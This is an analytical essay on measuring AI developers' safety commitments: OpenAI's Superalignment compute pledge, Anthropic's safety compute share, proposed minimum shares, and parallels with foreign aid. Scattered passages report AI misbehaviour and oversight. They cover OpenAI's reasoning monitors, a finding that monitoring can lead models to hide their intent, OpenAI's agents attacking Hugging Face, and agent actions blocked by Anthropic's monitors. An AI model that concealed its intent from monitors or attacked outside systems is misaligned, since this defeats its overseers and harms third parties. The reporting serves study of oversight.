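| 20 units a year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 3.2% |
| 5 units a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.8% |
| 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.8% |

The 20-unit and 5-unit readings both use the fixed base of July 2023. They differ because "compute" can mean a set of chips or an amount of computing. If OpenAI promised a fifth of its chips for four years, the researchers would get 20 units every year. If it promised a fifth of one year's computing, to be used over four years, they would get 20 units altogether, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly.

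If a company promises 20 percent of its growing compute, it commits more than six times as much as if it promises 20 units a year, and about 25 times as much as if it promises 5 units a year. Twenty units is a fifth of the company's compute in the first year but only 1.3 percent by the fourth.

OpenAI's computing capacity has grown faster than in the example. According to a summary of The Register's *OpenAI is still figuring out how to make money*, the company reported that its capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes this as a tripling every year. If the 100 units in the example tripled every year, the four-year total would be 4,000, and 20 units a year would be 2 percent of it. These figures measure electrical power, and newer chips do more computing with the same power, so the amount of computing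 probably grew even faster.

"Secured" is ambiguous too, because OpenAI didn't make clear in its announcement whether it counted contracts for future capacity. Epoch notes that OpenAI owns very little hardware and rents most of what it uses from cloud providers. By July 2023, it may have signed contracts for capacity that it would receive only later. If those contracts were for another 100 units a year (again an assumption), a fifth of its secured compute could be 40 units a year once the capacity arrived.

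### Was the promise vague?

OpenAI's promise specified the date as of which its compute would be counted, but not how much compute it had secured, what unit it was using, or how much it would deliver each year. One of Kahn's sources said that the team was never told whether to expect 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. That claim comes from a single unnamed person, but the announcement supports it because its wording is compatible with all three schedules. If OpenAI had published a yearly schedule in chip-hours, that would have ruled out two of them.

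Some critics have added to the confusion by ignoring the one thing OpenAI did specify. Quartz, in its summary of Fortune's report, described the pledge as "20% of its computing power", and the senators used similar words. In the example, that version of the pledge would require 507.5 units, but OpenAI promised at most 80, unless "secured" included future capacity. OpenAI had little reason to correct an error that made it look more generous, though, and Altman's own post in 2024 encouraged the mistake.

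### Did OpenAI break it?

If the insiders are right, OpenAI fell far short of the 20-unit reading while the team existed. One to two percent of the company's first-year compute is one to two units in the example, which is also less than the five units a year the team would have received if the smaller promise had been spread evenly.

The comparison with five units is less certain, because the four people quoted in The New Yorker may not have measured the team's share against the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If they meant the larger fleet OpenAI had when the team closed, the same percentages represent more compute. Two percent of 250 units, for example, is five units. Kahn's sources did use the July 2023 base, but they said only that the team got nothing close to 20 percent.

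On some readings of the promise, the reports don't show that OpenAI broke it. The four years run until July 2027, so the company could still deliver most of the compute in the final year. The reports also cover only one team's budget, while OpenAI promised the compute to a problem it expected many teams to work on. Other teams may have used some of it, but OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would show whether they did.

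Delivering late would let OpenAI keep the promise with a very small share of its later compute. In the example, the 17 units left for the fourth year are only 1.1 percent of the company's compute that year. But OpenAI probably didn't plan this from the start. If it had, it could have told the team so when it refused the requests, and Murati would have had no reason to call the commitment unrealistic. Most likely, OpenAI announced a large number without budgeting for it, and the wording happened to leave it a way to comply later.

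OpenAI is still open to a serious charge because it announced the team and the compute together, recruited researchers for the work, and then reportedly refused their requests for compute while the team was far below the promised level. Kahn reported that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. The team closed in 2024, so compute that arrives in 2027 would be too late to help it.

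### Did OpenAI change who the compute was for?

This complaint has the strongest evidence because it rests on OpenAI's own public statements rather than unnamed sources. In 2023, the company promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, but a year later it described the commitment as covering AI safety across the company.

OpenAI is right that the pledge was never only for the Superalignment team. The original announcement mentions many teams, which critics overlook when they treat Superalignment's budget as the whole pledge. But all those teams were supposed to work on the same problem, and OpenAI listed its work on current models, misuse, disinformation and bias separately. That list is hard to reconcile with Kwon's claim that the company had always intended the commitment to cover safety efforts generally.

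The change in wording can greatly reduce how much compute OpenAI has to add. Suppose it was already using 15 units a year on the safety of current models before the pledge. Under the 2023 wording, it would have to add 20 units a year for superintelligence alignment, for a total of 35. Under the 2024 wording, the existing 15 units count toward the 20, so it would have to add only five. If it was already using 20, it could keep the promise without adding anything.

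A broad definition can also include work that isn't research. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that a new system for monitoring OpenAI's models adds about a fifth to the compute used by the work it covers. This 20 percent is unrelated to the 2023 pledge, but monitoring is clearly a "safety effort" in the sense of Altman's post. If the system covered work that used 100 units of compute a year, it would use another 20 units, enough to meet the 20-unit reading without any compute going to research on superintelligence.

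## Does a developer's own safety research count as a contribution?

Anthropic measured how much of its research compute went to safety work in a sample week, 13 to 20 July 2026, and published a figure of about 6 percent (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters). Unlike OpenAI's 2023 pledge, the figure has a clear period and a clear total from which the percentage is taken. The work was done inside the company, so whether any of it counts as a contribution to others depends on what happened to the results.

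The figure appeared on 17 September in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside measures of how much of its research AI performs and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) listed alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and evaluation tests as examples of the safety work. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow down. One week is also a small sample. The share would have been lower if a large training run had started on 12 July, and higher if one had ended that day.

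### The 12 percent figure

Anthropic published a second number, 12 percent, and press reports differ on what it measures. Soni, Infobae, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and the Israeli newspaper Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* describe it as the share of compute for AI-driven research (research carried out by AI itself) that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

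The first reading is very probably right. Four reports give it, and Ghaffary's range makes sense only if both numbers are safety shares. No other report matches EconoTimes's version, which was published more than five weeks after the announcement. Ghaffary's wording is loose in two other ways. The 6 percent is a share of research compute, not of all computing resources, and the safety work included research as well as monitoring.

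If the first reading is correct, safety made up a larger share of AI-driven research than of all the research. AI-driven research then used at most about half of the research compute, and it used that much only if the rest included no safety work. If it used a quarter (an assumed figure), the safety share of the rest was about 4 percent. Safety research may be easier to hand over to AI agents, or Anthropic's safety teams may have started using them sooner.

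### Which jobs are safety work?

A company that wants to publish a share like this needs a record of the jobs on its chips and a rule for labelling them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes one method. The company logs every job with its chip-hours and details such as the user, chip type and data, then converts hours on different chips into a single unit, such as H100 equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers label each job as capability work (work that makes models more capable) or something else. The company also estimates how much of its capacity sat idle.

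The main difficulty is deciding what to label as safety research, because the same work can also make a product more useful. Suppose a developer trains a model to follow instructions more exactly. The model becomes safer, because a user who tells it to leave a database alone can now rely on it to do so. Customers will also pay more for a model that does what they ask. Both benefits come from a single training job, and nobody can say how many of its chip-hours to count as safety work. Tests can be just as hard to label. An evaluation that shows whether a model can break into computers also shows the company's engineers which hacking skills the model still lacks.

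According to Soni, Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. How conservative the figures are depends on how much of this work there was. In the example below, which uses assumed numbers, a company uses 100 units of research compute. It spends 4 units on work that improves only safety, 2 on work that mainly improves safety, 10 on work that improves both equally, and 84 on capability.

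| Rule for mixed work | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Any benefit to capability makes it capability work | 4% |
| Equal benefit makes it capability work | 6% |
| Equal benefit is split in half | 11% |
| Equal benefit makes it safety work | 16% |

Anthropic uses the second rule, which gives a lower figure than the third and fourth but is less strict than the first. Larsen and Dean propose the first rule, which counts anything that improves capability as capability work, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026) take a similar position in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather label harmless work as capability work than miss real capability work, although they concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification.

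Dean and Larsen want to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. A company facing such a limit would be tempted to relabel its capability projects, and so would a company that wants praise for its safety share. In the website version of their reallocation proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies publish descriptions of, say, 30 projects from outside the capability category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. Readers could then see what the company calls safety.

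A rule for limiting capability research isn't ideal for measuring contributions to shared safety work. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, which is sensible if the aim is to limit compute. It would be a mistake to do the same in a record of safety contributions, because an experiment that uses little compute but exposes a flaw in every developer's models could be the most valuable safety work of the year.

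### Six percent of what?

Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of its research compute, and the company also uses a lot of compute to serve customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If exactly 73 percent went to research, safety research received about 4.4 percent of total compute spending.

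That is only a rough figure. Anthropic had submitted its stock-market filing, or S-1, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission by late October (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). In a passage that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which it divides among paying customers, research, building new models and internal needs. Some of the 73 percent may therefore be internal use unrelated to research. Gan's table of inputs also puts paying customers at no more than 27 to 38 percent of compute spending, so the share outside paying customers could be as low as 62 percent.

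| Assumed research share of all compute | Safety research as a share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 73% | 4.4% |
| 62% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 3.0% |

The calculation also combines a share of spending with a share of computing, which is valid only if a dollar buys the same amount of computing in every use. The result changes if researchers get older and cheaper chips than customers do, or the reverse. And the accounts cover a longer period than one week in July.

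Larsen and Dean's invented example of a company disclosure shows how much a reported safety percentage can depend on the base the company chooses. The company uses 64 percent of all its compute for capability research, 4 percent for other research and 4 percent for classifiers that look for misuse. If all the other research is about safety, the company could truthfully report it as 4 percent of its compute or as about 6 percent of its research compute. It could also add the classifiers and truthfully report that 8 percent of all its compute goes to safety.

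### Compute as a measure of effort

According to Infobae, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. Some of the work consists of reading a model's answers, designing tests, interviewing experts or studying a small model closely, and skilled people are the scarce input. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 200 of them on safety, and each capability researcher uses four times as much compute as each safety researcher. Safety research then has 20 percent of the staff but about 6 percent of the compute.

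The share can also change while the safety work stays the same. If a company uses 6 units on safety and 94 on capability, then adds a training run that needs 50 more, its safety share falls from 6 to 4 percent. If it instead halves its capability research, the share rises to about 11 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported in August that OpenAI had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. A pause like that may well be good for safety, but it isn't research, and it raises the safety share even if the safety team does nothing new.

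Efficiency causes a similar problem. A team that finds a way to run the same experiment on half the chips appears to be doing less. If the company judged the team by how much compute it used, the team would have a reason not to make its experiments more efficient.

Compute has a large advantage over other measures because it is easier to verify. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chip use is recorded, but there may be no record of a researcher spending half a day on safety. If Anthropic keeps its labelling rule fixed and repeats the measurement, the trend could be informative even though any single figure is hard to interpret. Publishing the number of people working on safety alongside the compute share would correct much of the distortion.

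### Running safeguards

Safety spending also includes the cost of operating protections, which can use much more compute than research does. The best documented example is the monitoring system OpenAI described in August 2026. A monitor reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, while classifiers check the model's internal state. Both send anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear it in that time.

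The system covers training and evaluations in which models can use tools, for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and all use of a newer model, Astra. OpenAI put the compute it requires at "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output. In reinforcement learning, for example, the 20 percent applies to the model's many attempts at a task but not to the computation the developer then uses to adjust the model's weights, so it would be a smaller share of total training compute.

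OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its compute it monitors, according to The Next Web, so outsiders can't convert the 20 percent into a share of the total. The monitoring system would use 6 of every 100 units of compute if the monitored inference used 30, but only 1 if it used 5. In the first case, OpenAI would have a safety figure of 6 percent before doing any research, so a company should report monitoring and research separately.

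Monitoring protects the runs it covers only while OpenAI keeps it on. Outsiders benefit too, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only a month before, but another developer can't use OpenAI's monitor to watch its own agents. A research finding, by contrast, remains available to everyone who reads it. In 2025 OpenAI published its finding that this kind of monitoring doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent. Other developers can take that into account when they design their own monitors, even though the study probably used far less compute than the monitoring system does.

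Running a safeguard can still produce something to share. Mint reported that Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. A second monitor flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for more automated checks, and about 50 of those records reached a human. The monitors serve Anthropic, but other developers can compare their own systems with the published rates.

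### For and against counting internal work

Supporters of counting internal research can argue that a company's own scientists are often the only people who can do it, because they have the unreleased models, the training data and enough chips. Their findings are also public goods once shared. If a scorecard gave no credit for internal work, a company could improve its standing by closing a large safety team and giving a tenth of its budget to universities, even if the team had published more than the universities would.

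One argument against counting a developer's own safety research is that it is part of the cost of making a product people will buy. A bank wouldn't put a chatbot that ignored its instructions in front of customers. Some of the work is also secret, and outsiders have no reason to credit results they can't see or use. Finally, internal spending is so large that counting it would obscure what companies give to outsiders. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on compute. The first uses 4.4 percent of it on its own safety research and gives $7.5 million to outsiders, for a total of $447.5 million. The second uses 4 percent and gives outsiders $30 million, for a total of $430 million. The first has the higher total, even though the second gives outsiders four times as much.

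Both arguments are about spending, but a shared safety good is something others can use. A better test is whether the company has released the results of its research and whether outsiders can apply them.

| Internal work | Released? | Can others use it? | Shared safety good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tests of a model before its launch | No | No | No |
| A paper with a method and the code to run it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
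| A paper whose method needs secret data or models | Yes | Only the general idea | In part |
| A safety report on the company's own model | Yes | As information about that model | In part |
| A running monitor | No | No | No |
| Published error rates for the monitor | Yes | As a comparison | In part |
| A weakness reported privately to other developers | To them only | Yes | Yes |

The last row is there because publication isn't always wise. If a company finds a way to make any model give instructions for a weapon, a private warning under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is useful to other developers even if the public never hears of it.

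OpenAI's Superalignment team passes the test with at least one paper, its December 2023 work on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. The paper gave other researchers an approach to work on, however little compute the team received. If OpenAI had given the team the full 20 percent of compute it promised but kept every result private, none of the work would have been a shared safety good.

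The test's drawback is that it gives no credit for work that protects the public without helping other developers. A monitor that stops an attack on a hospital has done more good than most papers, but people expect any company to prevent harm from its own product. Listing internal safety spending separately would keep the information without counting it as a contribution.

It's also hard to put a dollar value on the research that qualifies. Suppose a company runs ten safety projects at $10 million each, and three of them lead to methods that others can use. The contribution could be $30 million, the cost of the three successes, or $100 million if the company had to try all ten to find them. Publishing the seven failures would strengthen the case for the larger figure, since other developers would then know not to repeat them. Listing the results instead of pricing them would avoid the dispute.

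### Proposed minimum shares

Several groups want developers to spend a minimum amount on safety. According to Gan, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is more than five times the 6 percent figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because budgets include salaries and "ethical use" may cover work that Anthropic's safety category leaves out.

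In an example with assumed numbers, a developer has a research budget of $10 billion, with $8 billion for compute and $2 billion for staff. Safety gets 6 percent of the compute budget and 20 percent of the staff budget, which comes to $880 million, or 8.8 percent of the total. Even if every researcher moved to safety and the compute split stayed the same, safety's share would reach only about 25 percent. When compute takes up this much of the budget, a developer can't spend a third of the total on safety without giving safety a much larger share of the compute.

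The AI Futures Project has proposed that AI companies devote minimum shares of their compute to serving customers and to transparent safety research. It also proposed limits on the models a company may use for research and a monthly ceiling on risk. The transparency requirement makes the research minimum much more relevant to shared safety goods, since secret work wouldn't count. A company could still meet the minimum with open research that nobody else finds useful.

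Larsen and Dean's November proposal sets a maximum for capability work instead. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable. IFP, an American think tank, would shift resources only if automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk. Policy would then encourage companies to move resources from the risky activities to wider use of AI or to research that makes automation safer.

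A cap can raise safety's share of research compute without much new safety research. In a slower version of Larsen and Dean's example company, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of all compute, and other research rises from 4 to 11 percent. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 percent. Other research therefore rises from 6 to about 37 percent of research compute. If it were all safety work, the company would pass a test requiring one-third of research compute to go to safety, even though its safety compute would have less than tripled.

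### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

Gan uses a mathematical model of a single developer to compare taking more compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. The developer starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. In the model, AI advances over 18 months from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts at everything, and the danger is that people permanently lose control of it.

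The danger at each moment has two parts. One builds up with time, because a capable model has repeated chances to misbehave, and the other with each advance in capability. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both by a factor of e<sup>−S</sup>, so knowledge gained early protects more of what follows. The model assumes that if safety's share of compute is *s*, knowledge grows at a speed, relative to the starting speed, of

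½ + ½√(*s* / 5%).

The first half is what the developer learns without any dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The second half has diminishing returns. A developer that quadruples its safety share, from 5 to 20 percent, learns only 50 percent faster. If this formula is even roughly right, shares of compute greatly exaggerate the differences in how much developers learn.

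Gan then allows customers to lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If customers give up the compute at a constant rate, safety work's share of compute rises to about 15 percent and customers' share falls to about 35 percent. Front-loading the safety work cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under a more optimistic starting assumption. Of the tested plans that also cut capability research, the best lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

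Taking compute for safety work from capability research, rather than from customers, slows the arrival of dangerous abilities and gives safety knowledge more time to build up. Relative to a plan that takes compute from customers at a constant rate, it removes 25 percent more danger per unit of compute. But it also delays the finished AI and everything customers would gain from it. Which source requires giving up less therefore depends on what happens to the research chips once the research is finished.

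| After the research ends | Customers' share of compute | Danger removed per unit of lost service, customers pay | Danger removed per unit of lost service, capability research pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the freed compute can serve customers | 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| None of it can | 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

In the first case, finishing late does a lot of harm, so drawing on customers does less harm. In the second, customers gain less when the research ends, so the delay harms them less and drawing on capability research is the less harmful choice. The answer changes when customers' later share is about 63.5 percent.

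The answer also depends on how much compute capability research already uses. The more it uses, the less time a developer loses for each unit it gives up. According to Gan, once capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, taking compute from it causes the smaller delay in every case. Anthropic is above that threshold at 73 percent, the top of Gan's range, but just below it at 62 percent, the bottom. The 73 percent includes all compute not used to serve paying customers, and excluding internal use would put the share below even 62 percent.

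Gan says that the probabilities come from an AI Futures Project scenario and are not estimates. The baseline assumes that the danger ends when the research does, that a rival matters only through a 12-month limit on delay, and that the regulator can see how the developer uses its compute and enforce the split. It also assumes that safety work doesn't advance capability, which excludes work that makes a model both more obedient and more useful. When Gan allows safety work to speed up capability, the loss of services under a fixed split changes, and a regulator who doesn't know the size of the effect can no longer be sure which splits stay within the limit on that loss.

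## Does a gift count in full if the giver had it to spare or gains from it?

Additionality is the amount a company gave beyond what it would have given without the commitment. Nobody can observe what it would have given, so an assessor has to estimate that from the company's earlier giving, its plans before the announcement, or the behaviour of similar companies that made no commitment.

Suppose a company gave universities $6 million of computing credits last year. This year it announces a $10 million safety commitment and counts the university programme towards it. If the programme would have continued at the same size anyway, the commitment adds $4 million. If the company had already planned to expand the programme to $8 million, the commitment adds only $2 million. But if the company was about to close the programme, the full $10 million is additional, even though $6 million of it continues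 an existing programme.

A gift of spare capacity can be fully additional and still cost the giver almost nothing. If the chips would have stood idle, researchers get hours they would not otherwise have had. Conversely, a company that cancels a $1 million grant to one safety fund and gives the money to another has spent $1 million without adding to total safety funding.

Credits that work only on the giver's own products, such as AWS's credits for the Genesis Mission, may replace money the recipient would have spent on those products anyway. The gift may still add to safety research if a research group uses the money it saved to hire someone. The gift may also bring the company a paying customer once the credits run out, because the group will have built its software around the company's models.

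Governments have argued about all this for decades in foreign aid, where the records are much better.

### Surplus vaccines

Official development assistance (ODA) is the standard measure of government aid to poorer countries. The Development Assistance Committee of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, decides what donors may count as ODA. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many of the committee's members ordered far more vaccine than they needed, partly because they had to order before they knew which vaccines would work. They later gave away some of the surplus and wanted to count it as aid.

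The committee usually values a gift in kind at its market price or, if there isn't one, at what the donor government paid. Vaccine prices varied too widely for the first method, and confidential contracts made the second hard to verify. In January 2022, the OECD's *Valuation of donations of excess COVID-19 vaccine doses to developing countries* proposed a flat $6.72 per dose. This was the weighted average price of the donated doses that Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, had delivered to eligible poorer countries by October 2021. Donors could not count pledges or expired doses, and doses normally needed at least ten weeks of shelf life on arrival. Donors also had to report surplus doses separately and compare the total with what they had spent.

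One member objected, so the OECD issued the price as guidance instead of a binding rule. Donors counted $2.3 billion of surplus doses as aid in 2021, or 1.3 percent of the total, according to the OECD's September 2022 update. Devex's *OECD warns donors against complacency as the worst is yet to come* put the number of doses at nearly 357 million, which works out at about $6.44 each.

Some aid researchers thought the right price for surplus COVID-19 doses was close to zero. The Center for Global Development's *What's the Right Price for Surplus COVID-19 Vaccines?* argued that rich countries had bought the doses to protect themselves, could not recover the money and had no other use for them. Vaccinating people abroad would also benefit the donors, because it would revive travel and trade and make new variants less likely. On this reasoning, the efficient price was negative, meaning that rich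 countries should have paid poorer ones to use the doses quickly.

Besides objecting to the price, a coalition of civil society groups argued in Eurodad's *CSOs call for entire plan to count donated excess Covid-19 vaccines* that donors should get no credit for relieving the shortage in poorer countries, because over-ordering had caused it. The OECD's main reply was that donors might sell their surplus if they got no credit for giving it away. Center for Global Development's *The Vaccine Mark-Up* argued that this risk was overblown, since selling would have looked terrible and most potential buyers could get free doses through COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme.

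The same article warned that Britain could profit from the flat price. It estimated that Britain had paid about $4.40 per dose. Because the government had a fixed aid target, claiming $6.72 per dose would have let it cut other aid by $2.32 more than it had spent on each dose, or $232 million over 100 million doses. Britain doesn't appear to have claimed the flat price. Ritchie estimated in *Counting excess vaccine donations as ODA inflated aid in 2021* that it recorded around $4.50 per dose.

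The safeguard was less convincing elsewhere. Ritchie found that Japan had counted AstraZeneca doses at the full $6.72, while Czechia, Belgium and Hungary recorded about $2.10 for the same vaccine. Japan had either paid more than three times as much or skipped the adjustment. Hungary, which had also donated more expensive vaccines, ignored the guideline and recorded an average of $10.59 across all its doses. Australia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United States donated surplus doses and counted none of them.

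The rule has been stricter since 2023. According to the OECD's *COVID-19 related activities in official development assistance (ODA)*, surplus doses now count as aid only if a developing country's authorities or an international health body directly requested them. Donors value each dose at $6.66 and must reduce the total if they spent less.

Much of this applies to computing credits. Companies also buy chips for their own use, sometimes have a surplus, and give away something that soon loses its value. A company that followed the OECD's rules would leave out pledges and expired credits, and would never claim more than it spent. In the earlier example, its claim would fall from $10 million to the $1.8 million supply cost. The request test would also be useful, because credits that researchers asked for are less likely to be ones the company merely wanted to get rid of.

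The comparison with surplus vaccines fails because a company can usually rent out its chips or train a model on them, whereas a government with too many vaccines could do little except donate them or let them expire. Valuing donated chip time near zero therefore makes sense only for hours when the chips would otherwise have been idle. The complaint about hoarding is also weaker for chips than for vaccines. Heavy buying by AI companies may raise chip prices for everyone else, but researchers can still rent chips, while in 2021 many poor countries could not get vaccines at all.

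### Aid that recipients must spend with the donor

Tied aid is aid that the recipient must spend on goods or services from the donor country or a small group of countries. The OECD's *Untying ODA* reports that tying can raise a project's cost by as much as 15 to 30 percent and lower its quality. The Global Partnership for Effective Development Co-operation gives the same range for many goods and services, and a higher one for food aid, but it cites an OECD document, so it isn't independent confirmation. At a premium of 15 to 30 percent, $100 of tied aid buys what $77 to $87 would buy on the open market.

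Eurodad's *More than half of aid spent on procurement* (2018) estimated that recipients' inability to shop around cost between $1.95 billion and $5.43 billion in 2016. Eurodad campaigns against tied aid, and the estimate's wide range shows how uncertain it is. Donors still tie some of their aid. Eurodad's *Exposing Tied Aid* put the tied share at more than 16 percent of the committee members' aid since 2012, or around $175 billion.

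Credits resemble tied aid because the recipient can't choose a cheaper or better supplier, and the donor's own industry gets the business. But a government that ties its aid still pays the supplier in cash. An AI company is both donor and supplier, so it pays only what the computing costs to provide. The gap between the announced value and the donor's cost can be much wider for credits than for tied aid.

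Taking 15 to 30 percent off every gift of credits would also be a mistake, because that estimate comes from goods and services available from other suppliers. It may be a fair guide for time on ordinary chips, which researchers can rent from many companies. But access to an unreleased model may have no other supplier, in which case the restriction reduces the gift's value to the recipient by little or nothing.

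### When one gift replaces another

A gift can be new for the giver and still add nothing to the total, because other givers may cut theirs in response. Economists call this crowding out. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) showed that a small redistribution of wealth among people who all contribute to a public good does not change the total they provide.

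A small example with assumed numbers shows why. Companies A and B each have $30 million to divide between their own business and a shared safety fund. Each chooses the gift that gives the highest result when it multiplies the money it keeps by the total in the fund. If B gives $10 million, A picks the gift *g* (in millions) that maximises

(30 − *g*) × (10 + *g*),

which is $10 million. B faces the same choice, so each company gives $10 million and the fund holds $20 million.

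Now suppose a customer worth $6 million moves from B to A. A raises its gift to $16 million, and B cuts its gift to $4 million. Each company still keeps $20 million, and the fund still holds $20 million. A can truthfully announce that it is giving 60 percent more, but safety research has no more money than before.

| Situation | A gives | B gives | Government gives | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10m | $10m | $0 | $20m |
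| $6m of income moves from B to A | $16m | $4m | $0 | $20m |
| Government taxes each company $3m and donates it | $7m | $7m | $6m | $20m |
| A pledges $16m from its original $30m | $16m | $7m | $0 | $23m |

In the third row, public money displaces private money dollar for dollar. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) traces this result to work from the early 1980s. The last row is closest to a voluntary pledge. A gives $6 million more and B gives $3 million less, which offsets half of A's increase. A also ends up worse off by its own measure, so it would make this pledge only if it gained something else from giving, such as a better reputation.

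That possibility is one of several exceptions to the result. In the basic model, givers care about the size of the fund and not about who paid. If they also enjoy giving for its own sake, which economists call a "warm glow", they cut their gifts less readily. Neutrality also fails if the redistribution involves someone who wasn't contributing, or makes a contributor stop. If $12 million moved from B to A in the example, B would give nothing, A would give $21 million, and the fund would grow by $1 million. According to Faias and colleagues, neutrality can also fail when the prices of other goods change or when social rules lead people to match what others give.

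Givers may also know too little about one another to respond in this way. Barbieri and Malueg found that with private information, crowding out can be less than one-for-one, exactly one-for-one, or more. The model also adds all contributions together, which isn't always right. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on everyone's total effort from those where it depends on whoever makes the least effort. If every developer has to secure its own models, one developer's large gift can't make up for another's carelessness.

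Several of these assumptions don't hold for AI companies. The companies publicise their gifts and presumably value the goodwill. Sometimes one commitment seems to prompt another, as when Sam Altman promised access for outside evaluators after Dario Amodei had proposed it. Complete crowding out is therefore unlikely, but one company's increase is poor evidence that the total rose. The founders of the AI Safety Fund, for example, don't publish their individual shares, so an outsider can't tell whether one gave less because another gave more.

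### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched a programme to find and fix security flaws in important software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for the model and $4 million in cash, so cash was about 4 percent of the announced total. Of the cash, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security projects, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

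Participants probably could not have got access otherwise, because Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. The $100 million in credits is harder to count in full, because several of the partners are among the richest companies in the world and could have paid. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Suppose that $70 million of the credits went to companies that would have bought the same usage at those prices, and $30 million went to volunteers and non-profits that could not have afforded it. Then only the $30 million would have paid for additional security work. Anthropic's project page and later updates do not give the actual split or how much of the $100 million participants have used.

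There is no sign that the credits came from an older programme under a new name. At the later prices, $100 million buys 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. It is not known whether Anthropic had the capacity to spare, but it has described its compute as a single pool shared by customers and research, so the credits would have displaced other work whenever the pool was fully in use.

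The credits were also tied to one model, which matters more if another model would have done as well. Anthropic reported in its May 2026 update that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in a version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Both models are Anthropic's, so this comparison doesn't show how other companies' models would have done. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called it "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, some recipients might have done better with cash to spend on any supplier.

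Anthropic gained from the project. Schneier called it a "fantastic PR move". Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which support much of its own infrastructure and much of the internet. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another $35 million in credits for open-source security alongside a paid scanning product that runs on the successor model.

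The benefit to others is real but hard to measure. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the model's most serious findings in open-source projects and confirmed that about 91 percent were genuine. But only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had a fix. Anthropic said it was early and some fixes go unannounced. Five months into the project, VulnCheck, a security company, counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings, or 0.8 percent, but most of those findings had not yet reached a maintainer. Among the 2,736 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, about 7 percent had been fixed.

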